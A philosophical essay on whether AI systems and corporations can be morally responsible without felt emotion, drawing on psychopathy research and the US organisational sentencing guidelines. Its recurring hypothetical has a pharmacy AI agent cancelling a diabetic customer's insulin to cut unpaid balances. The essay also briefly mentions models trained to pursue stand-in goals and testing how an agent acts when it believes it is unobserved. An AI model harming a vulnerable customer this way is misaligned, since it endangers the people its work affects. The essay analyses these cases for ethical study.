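Several philosophers have used the argument from understanding against AI systems. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that behave exactly as people do. They give to charity, betray their friends and apologise, but they feel no pain, empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that such creatures are conceivable but that they would not be moral agents, and that algorithms resemble them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

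1. An agent is morally responsible only if it can act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent has to understand why it matters.
3. Only an agent that has felt pleasure and pain can understand why harming someone matters.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore, algorithms are not morally responsible.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. She would say the same of the pharmacy's AI agent, even if it had read the diabetic woman's letter and kept supplying the insulin. Its so-called values would only be a list of items with numerical weights. Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, so an agent without feelings would also lack moral motivation.

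Premise 3 is weaker than most versions of the emotion requirement. It requires only sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, though Véliz thinks that responsibility may require moral emotions as well. An agent also does not need to have felt the particular pain in question. For example, someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

Some of Véliz's supporting evidence is out of date. She writes that people cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. Her examples include software that helps expensive, low-quality colleges find poor and vulnerable people to advertise to. That software could not consider whether its task was wrong. A language model can take into account considerations that no programmer foresaw, and a letter from a customer who is about to run out of insulin may change what it does. This weakens the claim that algorithms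 cannot respond to what people tell them, but premise 3 is about feeling, so Véliz could still deny that the model understands the letter.

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks moral emotions are required, not just sentience. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) explains his view that nobody can fully grasp the concept "morally wrong" without mastering when certain emotions are appropriate. Rodogno gives the analogy of a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of everything she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but she would not grasp why some colours seem calming, because that depends on how they look.

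Semler replies that this sets too high a standard for having a concept. The blind woman surely has the concept of red, even if she is missing something about red. She can also learn that blue calms people and study how it does so. Like the colour-blind driver, an agent without moral emotions could learn from others which acts are wrong.

Semler also argues against Véliz more generally by imagining a robot that has every capacity a moral agent needs except consciousness. One of these capacities is responsiveness to moral reasons, which Semler divides into three abilities: noticing a morally relevant fact, counting it for or against an action, and acting differently if the facts are different. None of these obviously requires a feeling. The pharmacy's AI agent would have all three if it noticed that the woman was nearly out of insulin, treated this as a reason not to cancel, and would have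 cancelled if she had had plenty left.

The robot would also need moral understanding. Semler adopts Alison Hills's test, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. Semler accepts that experience often deepens understanding, but doubts that it is essential. People know why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they have no idea what its suffering is like. Someone who has only experienced ordinary sadness should not claim that it taught her what depression is.

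Véliz can point out that everyone in these examples has felt something. A person who has stubbed a toe has at least a starting point for thinking about an octopus, and the robot has none. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative. But Véliz still has to explain how having felt something helps with wrongs that do not hurt. If a man secretly reads his sister's diary and she never finds out, he has wronged her without causing her pain. Remembering a stubbed toe will not help him see why this was wrong. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for cruelty than for wrongdoing in general.

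Véliz considers the objection that an algorithm that behaves like a moral agent should count as one. She doubts that any algorithm will behave that way, because instructions are only stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, a program instructed to avoid making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Programmers can add an exception for vaccines, but the program will still go wrong in cases they did not expect. This argument is strong against programs that follow a list of rules, but it applies less clearly to language models, which learn much of their behaviour from examples, although training can also teach a model to aim at a stand-in.

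Her greater worry is that blaming algorithms will let the people who design and use them escape responsibility. This is a good reason to be careful, but it does not show that algorithms lack moral agency. Blaming the AI agent would not by itself excuse the manager who told it to reduce unpaid balances.

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) gives another argument against the consciousness requirement. He argues that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency, because people are good at telling who is a moral agent but do not know for certain who is conscious. Two obvious replies are that people may well know that other humans are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are difficult to check. Gudmunsen therefore restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to establish. But this restriction weakens the argument, because people have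 no agreed way of recognising non-human moral agents and disagree, for example, about companies.

Gudmunsen thinks that a moral agent must both respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, and that artificial systems normally fail to meet both conditions at once. Some rely on other people's moral judgement, and others are not autonomous because of how their makers designed them. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising way to get an artificial moral agent is to let one evolve. If Gudmunsen is right, present AI systems are not blameworthy, but for reasons other than their lack of feeling.

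Semler's reply is also limited to moral agency, and Semler accepts that it will not persuade philosophers who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, such as Strawson and Shoemaker. An AI system might fully understand that it had wronged the woman and still be unable to give her family the response they want, or to suffer as Carlsson thinks a blameworthy agent deserves to.

### Whether companies are a good model for AI

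Those who think AI systems could be responsible often appeal to corporations. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argues that since criminal law already applies to corporations, it would be unreasonable to exclude AI systems, which resemble people more closely. List starts from the fact that economists explain what firms do by attributing goals and beliefs to them. If there is no good way to explain a firm's behaviour without doing this, he argues, there is provisional reason to think that the firm really has them, and the same reasoning applies to a sufficiently capable AI system. This argument supports only the claim that both are intentional agents, and List says that moral agency requires more.

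Velasquez denied in 1983 that corporations are responsible for anything. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that we can learn almost nothing about AI from the corporate debate. They list several differences between companies and AI systems, most of which follow from the fact that companies consist of people and act through them.

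| Difference | Corporation | AI agent | Does it concern feeling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Consists of human agents | Consists of parts that are not agents | No |
| Action | Acts only through people | Acts by itself once people have built it | No |
| Change | If its members give up a prejudice, they will begin to remove it from company policy | Keeps a prejudice even after its programmer has given it up | No |
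| Excuse | Its members make it act as it does | Has no members who could make it act | No |
| Escape | Blaming it may let the people who carried out the act go free | No person carried out the act | No |
| Priority | People may sacrifice members' interests to the company's | Nobody worries about sacrificing a computer chip | Indirectly |
| Deterrence | Blaming it gives shareholders a reason to keep its managers in check | Has no members to deter | Indirectly |
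| Innocent people | Punishing it also hurts staff who did nothing wrong | Has no innocent members to hurt | Indirectly |
| Sting | Somebody feels the punishment, usually the shareholders | Nobody feels it, at least for now | Yes |

Only the last difference is directly about feeling, and it matters less to the emotion requirement than it may seem. If a court fines the pharmacy company, the shareholders feel the loss, but their distress is not the company's, just as the delivery driver's guilt was not. Wiping the AI agent's memory, by contrast, might hurt nobody. This is a difference in what punishment achieves, and it does not show that the company itself can feel anything the AI agent cannot.

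Bhargava and Velasquez's main argument is that companies would not be blameworthy even if they had feelings and reactive attitudes. They argue that if the people who carried out a corporate act were responsible for it, the company had no choice, like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has rewired to make him do what the neuroscientist wants. An autonomous AI agent has no members to control it in this way, so it lacks this excuse.

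Björnsson and Hess would reply that a company's members are more like its brain than like an intruder in it. The neuroscientist comparison also fits the pharmacy case badly, because every member of the accounts committee would have continued supplying the insulin.

When no member is responsible, Bhargava and Velasquez instead ask defenders of corporate responsibility to show that the company's own attitudes produced the act, and to explain when a company would have an excuse. For example, if a foreign government had planted an agent in BP who caused the oil spill, BP would surely not be to blame. The demand is fair, but Björnsson and Hess seem able to meet it, because the agent would have been following his own plan and not BP's commitments.

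The claim that AI agents act without people is also too simple. People at the pharmacy gave the program its goal, let it cancel deliveries and decided not to have a person check its decisions. None of them cancelled the woman's insulin, so Bhargava and Velasquez can still say the program acted by itself. But human decisions contribute to what both corporations and AI agents do, and anyone who wants to know whom to blame will have to look at those decisions.

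Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same difference. He argues that a company's members are the reason it has no excuse, whereas Bhargava and Velasquez think they give it one. He says an agent is responsible only if it controls its actions, intends them and knows what harm they may do. He thinks machines at first appear to meet these conditions as well as companies do, but he sees a difficulty with control. If someone secretly implants in you the desire to hurt your neighbour, you may do exactly what you want and still not be to blame. Courtenage argues that designers do something similar to machines by deciding what a machine will seek and how it will judge its options. Founders design companies too, but a company makes its choices through people who can choose freely.

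Courtenage allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were abstract enough to leave the important choices to it. It is hard to tell whether language models meet this condition. Their developers do not write each value into them, and training sometimes produces behaviour the developers did not want, but a machine that departs from its design may be faulty rather than free. Either way, the argument that a machine is excused because its designers settled what it wanted does not depend on emotion. It would apply equally to a machine that felt terrible guilt.

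Courtenage also rejects the claim that responsibility requires consciousness. He points out that small children are conscious but not responsible, which shows only that consciousness is not enough for responsibility. His better argument is that people boycott and blame companies even though they know companies are not conscious. Sepinwall thinks this practice is either confused or really aimed at individuals. Courtenage can show that people don't require consciousness when they assign blame in everyday life, but he can't show that they are right not to require it.

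According to Courtenage, Stephanie Collins thinks that a responsible agent needs a felt awareness that it will be doing wrong. On this view, a company can have this awareness because some of its members have it, but a machine cannot. The argument from understanding would then count against AI systems but not against companies. But this view depends on treating the members' awareness as the company's own, and Björnsson and Hess deny that people may treat members' guilt that way.

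### Whether a language model can commit itself

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not responsible for anything, and does so without a premise about emotion. The core of the argument is this:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it can make commitments.
2. To make commitments, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
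3. Language models can do neither.
4. Therefore, language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet thinks that a language model's output is like a thermometer's reading. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is broken rather than mistaken. A woman who thinks she sees a dog in the yard can be mistaken, because her thought means something to her. If she promises to feed the dog, she can later recognise whether she kept her promise. On this view, an AI agent could write "I promise to send your insulin", but the words would be a promise only to the person who read them.

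The title refers to how a language model produces text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software selects one, often partly at random. So the same letter might lead to a cancellation on one run and a delivery on the next. Keshet points out that the model is not choosing between alternatives when its output varies, just as a coin does not choose how it lands.

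That is right, but it doesn't settle the main question, which is whether the computation that produces the probabilities responds to reasons. Software can remove the randomness by always picking the most probable word, without changing that computation. Keshet says the computation follows statistical patterns and does not respond to reasons. But a process can have more than one true description. Neuroscientists can describe a decision as a pattern of electrical activity, and it may still be a decision. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict the next word, and does not discuss the later training in which developers reward models for good results. That training might also fail to make a model's words mean anything to it, but this needs an argument.

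Keshet's most useful evidence is that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. A company has records of its past decisions, and others hold it to them, but a language model that starts each conversation afresh has no comparable history.

It is less clear that companies pass Keshet's test. A contract means something to the directors who sign it, but it may not mean anything to the company. If the directors' understanding is enough, companies can make commitments because of their members, and AI systems cannot. If the contract has to mean something to the company itself, companies may fail too. Keshet also denies that a system has beliefs whenever it is useful to treat it as having them. List attributes beliefs to companies and AI systems for a similar reason, so anyone who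 accepts Keshet's view here needs another reason to think that companies have beliefs.

### The two kinds of agent compared

Suppose someone tells the pharmacy's AI agent that the woman is in hospital. It writes her a full apology, restores her deliveries and recommends that the pharmacy pay her bill. This looks like the start of functional guilt, but a conversation does not normally alter the underlying model, and unless something else changes, the agent may cancel another patient's insulin tomorrow. It would then lack the lasting change that Björnsson and Hess include in their profile of guilt and that the company achieved with its new rule.

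The AI agent could save a note about the case and consult it before each later decision. If the note led it to check on customers who needed inhalers or heart medicine, and not just insulin, that would be better evidence of functional guilt than the apology. But if the managers wrote the note or retrained the model, the reform would be at least partly theirs. It can also be hard to say which agent ought to change, because many copies of one model may be running at once, and the copy that apologised may share no memory with the rest. The best candidate is probably the model together with whatever stored information guides its later decisions, because together they could retain the lesson.

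Companies also differ from AI systems in having employees who can notice new kinds of wrong for them. An AI system has learned from huge amounts of text by people who felt guilt and sympathy, so in a sense it also borrows moral understanding, as Hormio thinks companies do. But the people who wrote the text do not know what the system is doing, so they cannot object to it as employees can object to what their company is doing.

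The table below applies each argument for the emotion requirement to corporations and AI systems, first with felt emotions and then with their functional counterparts.

| Argument | Reading | Corporations | AI systems | Premise behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Felt | Not blameworthy | Not blameworthy unless they can feel guilt | Blame aims to make its target feel guilty |
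| Communication | Functional | Can be blameworthy if they admit and repair wrongs and change their ways | Could be blameworthy if their admissions had a lasting effect on what they did | Blame aims only at acknowledgement and repair |
| Understanding | Felt | Not blameworthy unless their members' feelings count as theirs | Not blameworthy unless they can feel, since they have no members | Feeling is part of grasping why an act is wrong |
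| Understanding | Functional | Can be blameworthy, with members who notice new wrongs | Could be blameworthy if they noticed new wrongs reliably by themselves | Emotions only alert an agent to moral reasons |
| Desert | Felt | Not blameworthy | Not blameworthy unless they can suffer guilt | To be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty |
| Desert | Functional | The argument no longer applies | The argument no longer applies | An unfelt state is not suffering, so it cannot be the pain that wrongdoers deserve |

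These conclusions concern only the emotion requirement. Even if an AI system passed every functional test, Courtenage's excuse about design might still apply, and Keshet would still deny that the system had committed itself to anything.

If responsibility requires felt emotions, the argument is stronger against companies than against AI systems, because few philosophers think a company could feel anything except through its members. Véliz thinks there is not enough evidence that algorithms feel anything, just as there is not enough for rocks. She suspects that feeling requires a body, with a heart that beats faster and skin that sweats. But she accepts that machines might one day be enough like people to warrant caution, and that a sentient robot could have its own values. Bhargava and Velasquez also accept that future AI agents may be able to suffer. Researchers have since found emotion-related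 states inside language models that influence the models' behavior, although a state can influence behavior without being felt.

On these readings, sentience alone would not make an AI system blameworthy. A mouse can feel pain, but nobody thinks it deserves to feel guilty. The system would have to be capable of guilt, or whatever other emotion the argument requires. If it were, the argument would still count against the pharmacy company but not its software.

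For now, companies are more likely to lose moral abilities by using AI than AI systems are to gain them. When the pharmacy replaces its accounts committee with a program, nobody who could be troubled by the woman's letter reads it. If companies depend on their members for moral understanding, as Hormio thinks, the pharmacy may then be less able to recognise that it is wronging her. But it could have kept a person in that role. If it ignored an obvious danger when it decided not to, the family can blame the pharmacy for that decision, as well as the managers who made it.

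## Evidence from people who lack guilt or empathy

Psychopaths are the usual test of the emotion requirement because they are the closest human example of agents who reason well but feel little guilt. In *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, Wonderly describes psychopathy as a personality disorder that combines antisocial behaviour with shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and an inability to feel guilt. Psychopaths typically do at least as well as other people on intelligence tests, and Wonderly notes that many are skilled manipulators. If they cannot see why cruelty is wrong, this supports the claim that moral understanding depends on emotion. If they can, an agent may be able to understand why an act is wrong without being able to feel guilty about it.

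Psychologists who assess offenders mostly use a checklist developed by Robert Hare. They score a person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items, and the usual threshold for psychopathy is 25 or 30 points out of 40. Only two of the items are lack of remorse and lack of empathy, so someone could score 0 on both and still reach 36. A high score for lack of remorse means that the assessor saw little sign of remorse. The person may still be capable of feeling it, and the emotion requirement concerns that capacity. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher of science, says in the University of Toronto's *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma* that a person's score can depend on whether the prosecution or the defence hired the psychologist.

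Psychopaths may also reason less well than their intelligence scores suggest. In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) argues that their practical reasoning is impaired, so philosophers who base morality on reason can explain psychopaths' failings as well as those who base it on emotion. In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2013) mentions a prisoner who planned careers in cooking, surgery, aviation and architecture without being qualified for any of them. If he also failed to see why he should not hurt people, the cause might be poor reasoning rather than a lack of guilt.

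### Whether psychopaths can tell that an act is wrong

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested psychopaths with a task designed for children. Children as young as three distinguish moral rules from conventions. They say that pulling someone's hair is wrong even if the teacher allows it, but that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it. Blair described eight playground incidents to a small group of patients and asked whether each act was permissible, and whether it would still be permissible if the teacher said so. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* reports that the law classed these patients as having Psychopathic Disorder. Patients low in psychopathy drew the usual distinction, but those high in psychopathy did not.

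Blair concluded that psychopaths do not empathise with victims and so see no special reason against hurting people. Yet the psychopaths he studied tended to say that harmful acts, such as hair-pulling, and breaches of convention were both wrong even if the teacher allowed them. Blair thought they were trying to show that they had reformed and deserved release.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl removed this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, so calling every act wrong no longer helped. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

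Levy objects that Blair asked what the patients themselves thought, whereas in the new version prisoners had to predict what most people would think. An anthropologist can make such predictions about a community whose morality she rejects. Levy also notes that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, and that those who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist did worse. One would expect both results if clever prisoners could work out the pattern and the others had to rely on their own moral judgement.

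A study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* asked some online volunteers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ in both their personal standards and their knowledge of society's standards. The volunteers had not been diagnosed with anything, though, so the study may reveal little about people who score very high on psychopathic traits.

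The differences are small when researchers pool studies that use other tasks. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, which means that psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the overall figure may be too high.

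Some of the tasks were also poor tests of moral understanding. In one, participants decide whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five people. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to push him as a sign of a moral deficit, but some philosophers think pushing him is right. Most samples were students or members of the public who had filled in questionnaires, and the analysis left out Blair's task.

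Psychopathy may involve a narrower moral deficit. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits affected people's judgements about frightening someone more than their judgements about injuring someone. This fits Levy's quotation from a psychopathic rapist, who said he did not understand his victims' fear because "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant". Someone who has never minded being afraid could still know that injuries are bad, so he would lack only part of moral understanding.

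### Whether psychopaths lack empathy

Larsen has also questioned whether psychopaths lack empathy at all. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review in which he and his colleagues collected 66 studies of people assessed with Hare's checklist. Some studies used empathy questionnaires, and others asked participants to identify emotions from faces or videos. Of 1,672 results, 89% showed no statistically significant difference. High-powered studies, which are better able to detect a deficit, had an even greater share of null results than low-powered ones.

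In Rorotoko's *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen says that claims of deficient empathy and impaired moral psychology do not withstand sustained testing. But counting null results does not measure the size of a difference, and many of the studies reported too little for the reviewers to calculate an average. If there were no differences, about 5% of results should be significant by chance, but 11% were. The reviewers suspect that flexible analysis explains the excess, though some of it could be real. A person can also recognise a frightened face without caring, and the review did not test for guilt.

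Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants and found that people with stronger psychopathic traits did tend to share other people's feelings less. Research of this kind relies heavily on questionnaires, and people who describe themselves as callous on one may simply do so again on another. Larsen's review covers people assessed for psychopathy, whereas Shukla and Upadhyay's covers a personality trait that anyone can have to some degree. The evidence therefore does not justify assuming that an offender who meets Hare's threshold has no empathy.

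### What guilt does in other people

Björnsson and Hess value the pain of guilt only for its effects, and experiments on people without a diagnosis give some idea of those effects. In *The Effects of Feelings of Guilt on the Behaviour of Uncooperative Individuals in Repeated Social Bargaining Games* (2003), Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au used a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. Players who had been uncooperative cooperated more after the experimenters made them feel guilty.

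People who feel guilty sometimes make amends at someone else's expense. In *What Is Moral About Guilt?* (2011), Ilona de Hooge and colleagues asked participants to divide money between themselves, someone they felt guilty towards and a third person. Guilty participants gave more to the person they had wronged, but took the money from the third person's share rather than their own. The pharmacy company would be doing the same if it compensated the diabetic woman by cutting its warehouse staff's wages. Björnsson and Hess include compensating victims in their profile, but do not specify who should pay.

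These experiments suggest that guilt changes behaviour, but they can't show that only a felt state could have this effect, because every participant could feel. Researchers can test this using software agents with simulated guilt.

### The comparison with autism

In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Kennett challenges the idea that psychopaths behave badly because they lack empathy. Psychologists have often said that autistic people lack empathy too, yet autistic people do not generally share psychopaths' indifference to morality. Autistic children distinguish moral from conventional rules in the task that Blair used. Kennett concludes that the central moral motive is a concern to act on reasons or do one's duty, as Kant thought, and that Hume was wrong to base morality on sympathy.

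The comparison is weaker if "empathy" means different things in the two cases. Someone may have trouble telling that a friend is upset but be very concerned once he knows. If many autistic people are like this, they have trouble reading others, but a sentimentalist can say that their moral concern still comes from sympathy. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) challenges the claim that autistic people lack moral empathy, and argues that other people often fail to empathise with them.

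Dana Nelkin's *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* accepts that many autistic people have moral understanding and are rightly held accountable, and tries to explain why psychopaths might differ. Autism is a poor test of whether responsibility requires guilt, because autistic people can feel guilty. But it does suggest that an agent can be responsible even if people have to tell it, in words, that it has hurt them.

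### Whether psychopaths deserve blame

Philosophers who excuse psychopaths do so for various reasons. Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, mentions arguments that they lack moral understanding, a kind of moral rationality, personhood or full reactive attitudes. Levy tries to show that they deserve less blame even if they know what morality requires. He argues that:

1. How much blame an act deserves depends on what the agent intended and which reasons the agent was aware of.
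2. It is worse to ignore a moral reason one understands than to fail to register it as a moral reason at all.
3. Psychopaths may know that there are rules against causing distress, but do not understand why distress matters.
4. Therefore, psychopaths deserve less blame than other people who cause the same distress.

Levy supports this with the example of a psychopath in a slave-owning society who fails to help hunt down an escaped slave. His neighbours think he has broken a moral rule, but to him it is only a rule that other people accept. Levy says the psychopath should be excused, and that breaking a genuine moral rule looks the same to him. However, the psychopath does not need an excuse in this example, since he was right not to help. The example therefore does not show that failing to understand a genuine moral rule is an excuse for breaking it.

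Levy's other argument starts from the claim that killing a person is so bad because it cuts short the person's plans and projects. Many psychopaths seem unable to imagine their own pasts and futures as vividly as long-term planning requires, so Levy doubts that they can understand what they are taking from a victim. He admits that this excuse may not cover psychopaths who plan successfully, such as those who do well in business.

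Nelkin thinks that psychopaths cannot be cruel in the sense that matters for blame, because they cannot recognise the moral considerations that a cruel person disregards. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, defends the opposite view. He grants that a psychopath may be unable to think in moral terms about his victim's standing. But the psychopath can still judge that the victim's pain gives him no reason to stop, and Talbert thinks this judgement is enough to show the disregard that makes resentment fitting.

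Talbert's view explains why people resent a con man who shrugs off his victim's distress, even if he has never felt guilt. A tiger also ignores its victim's pain, but it does not consider whether the pain is a reason to stop. Levy's view is more plausible as a claim about how much blame psychopaths deserve, since it seems worse to hurt someone while fully appreciating what one is doing. He thinks some psychopaths might deserve no blame at all, but this requires a much deeper failure of understanding than the experiments have found in most people with high psychopathy scores.

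American courts normally hold psychopaths criminally responsible, though some scholars think they should be able to plead insanity. In many places that plea depends on whether the defendant knew that his act was wrong, and Aharoni and colleagues' results make it harder to claim that psychopaths as a group lack this knowledge. In practice the diagnosis often counts against an offender, because a court that accepts that he lacks empathy may treat him as dangerous and give him a more restrictive sentence. Levy would regard the same deficit as a reason to blame him less.

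Courts have also heard claims that psychopathy is a brain disorder. Larsen's *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* reports that brain-scan research on psychopathy first reached an American courtroom in 2009, in the murder case of Brian Dugan. Larsen and his colleagues later found that 64% of 791 results from structural brain scans were null, but that on average only 9% of the results reported in review articles were. Lawyers who relied on those reviews would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was.

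### From psychopaths to companies and AI systems

Even clear evidence that people need guilt to understand morality would not show that companies or AI systems need it, because they may reach that understanding in a different way. Children normally learn that hurting others is wrong partly because other people's distress upsets them. A psychopath may lack this response and have nothing to replace it. A company, however, can rely on its staff and procedures, and a language model learns from what people have written about right and wrong.

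Levy would answer that it matters how an agent learns morality. His anthropologist knows the local rules but stops following them when she leaves, because for her they are only other people's rules. A company or an AI system might treat moral rules the same way. One test is what it does when the rules allow the harm. If the law let the pharmacy company cut off customers without warning and no newspaper was likely to notice, a company that still called them first would be treating their safety as a reason in itself.

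Blair's question is a poor test for an AI agent. If someone asked the pharmacy's program whether it would be wrong to cancel the woman's insulin even if the manager allowed it, the program could have learned the expected answer from its training text, just as the anthropologist could learn it from the people she studies. A more informative test would be to give the program permission to cancel and see what it did with the woman's letter when it had no sign that anyone was checking.

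Levy's argument about planning does not fit companies well, because they can plan decades ahead. An AI agent that keeps no record from one task to the next is more like a psychopath stuck in the present. Notes could help the agent plan, though Levy might say that planning from notes differs from imagining one's own future.

If Talbert is right, the pharmacy company could deserve resentment for deciding that the woman's illness was no reason to keep supplying her, and so could the AI agent if it can make such judgements. But psychopaths are an imperfect precedent for agents that feel nothing, because they can feel anger, pleasure and pain. They meet Véliz's condition that a responsible agent must be sentient, so someone who accepts that condition could blame psychopaths and still excuse the company and the AI agent.

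The argument from desert is harder to test experimentally. On Carlsson's account, a person who was never capable of guilt cannot deserve to feel it, so he is not blameworthy, however well he understood what he was doing. Anyone who thinks such a person could still deserve blame for a carefully planned murder has a reason to reject Carlsson's account, and therefore the argument from desert for excusing companies and AI systems.

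## Sentencing records: credit for corporate cooperation, remediation and acceptance of responsibility

US federal judges fine a convicted company less if it reports its crime, helps the investigators and accepts responsibility. When a human offender does these things, people tend to take them as signs of remorse. Most philosophers in this debate agree that a company feels nothing, so these sentencing rules show how a legal system can respond to signs of remorse without expecting the offender to feel it.

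The rules come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch that writes guidelines for federal judges. Its chapter on organisations took effect in November 1991. The current edition, *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), covers companies, partnerships, unions, charities and governments.

An organisation is generally liable under federal criminal law for crimes its employees commit on its behalf. A court can therefore convict a company even if its directors knew nothing about the crime and its rules forbade it, so one can infer little from a conviction alone about how far the company itself was at fault. The sentencing guidelines address the company's fault separately through a culpability score, which raises or lowers its fine.

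### How a court calculates the fine

Suppose the pharmacy company has 300 employees, and a court convicts it of billing an insurer for insulin it never sent. One of the company's directors took part in the fraud.

The judge begins with the base fine, which measures how serious the offence was. It is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that grades offences by seriousness, what the company gained from the crime, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Suppose the base fine is $10 million.

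The judge then works out the culpability score. Every organisation starts with 5 points, and the judge adds or subtracts points as follows.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 5 |
| Managers took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it, or tolerance of it was widespread | +1 to +5, depending mainly on the organisation's size |
| Similar misconduct in the past | +1 if within ten years, +2 if within five |
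| The offence violated a court order or a condition of probation | +1 or +2 |
| Obstruction of justice | +3 |
| An effective compliance programme was in place at the time | −3 |
| Accepted responsibility | −1 |
| Accepted responsibility and fully cooperated | −2 |
| Accepted responsibility, fully cooperated and promptly reported the offence | −5 |

An organisation that qualifies for more than one of the last three credits receives only the largest. The pharmacy company's score rises by 3 points to 8 because a director took part and the company has at least 200 employees.

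Finally, the judge multiplies the base fine by two numbers that depend on the score. For scores from 1 to 10, the lower multiplier is a fifth of the score and the upper one is twice that. A score of 8 therefore gives multipliers of 1.6 and 3.2. The company's credits would change the range like this:

| What the pharmacy company does after the fraud | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns a credit | 8 | $16–32 million |
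| Accepts responsibility | 7 | $14–28 million |
| Also cooperates fully | 6 | $12–24 million |
| Also reports the fraud promptly, before anyone is about to expose it | 3 | $6–12 million |

The judge normally picks a fine within the range, but must also consider the general purposes of sentencing and can go outside it.

Accepting responsibility takes an eighth off the pharmacy company's minimum fine, and doing everything on the list takes off more than three fifths. The same credits reduce the fine by a larger proportion when a company's score is lower. If nobody in authority had been involved, the company's score would have started at 5, and prompt reporting would have brought it down to 0. The multipliers for a score of 0 or less are 0.05 and 0.2, so the company's fine range would have fallen from $10–20 million to $0.5–2 million.

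Cooperating and accepting responsibility may not lower the fine range for a company with a very high score, because the multipliers stop rising at 10 points. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees had a guilty director and a conviction for a similar fraud three years earlier. Its score would be 12, and the credit would bring it down only to 10, so its fine range would stay the same. The judge could still consider the lower score when choosing a fine within the range.

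To earn the 3-point credit for a compliance programme, a company must have taken reasonable care to prevent and detect offences, and encouraged a culture of ethical conduct, before the crime. The programme can qualify even if it failed to stop this crime. But the credit is usually unavailable if a senior manager took part, as at the pharmacy company. There is an exception if the compliance staff report directly to the board, took no part in the offence and uncovered it before outsiders did, and if the company promptly reported it. If a company met all these conditions and those for the 5-point credit, its score would fall from 8 to 0.

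According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), a new table of base fines takes effect on 1 November 2026 unless Congress intervenes. An offence that now carries a base fine of $10 million would carry one of $15 million if the company committed it on or after that date. With the same multipliers, a score of 8 would mean a fine of $24–48 million, and the full set of credits would lower the minimum by $15 million instead of $10 million.

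### What a company has to do to earn the credits

The credits depend on conduct. To count as accepting responsibility, a company must have "clearly demonstrated recognition and affirmative acceptance of responsibility for its criminal conduct". Pleading guilty before trial and truthfully admitting what happened will usually be enough, unless the company does something else inconsistent with accepting responsibility. The credit is not meant for a company that denies the facts at trial, loses, and only then expresses remorse. Its remorse might be sincere, but the judge is supposed to look mainly at what it said and did before trial.

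Full cooperation means telling investigators everything relevant that the company knows, starting at about the time it officially learns of the investigation. A good test is whether investigators could use the information to identify who was responsible. The U.S. Sentencing Commission looks at the company's cooperation, not that of its staff. If the guilty director refuses to talk, the pharmacy company can still get full credit for handing over his emails. A report to the authorities earns the 5-point credit only if the organisation directed it, so an accountant who secretly tips off the government does not earn the credit for her employer.

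The guidelines thus distinguish the company's response from its members' responses, as Björnsson and Hess do when they insist that a company's guilt must be its own. But a judge may also decide that the chief executive should appear at sentencing to signify that the organisation accepts responsibility. This resembles LeBar's suggestion that executives can express a company's remorse because the company has appointed them to do it. The guidelines do not require the chief executive to feel anything, or even to have been at the company when the crime happened.

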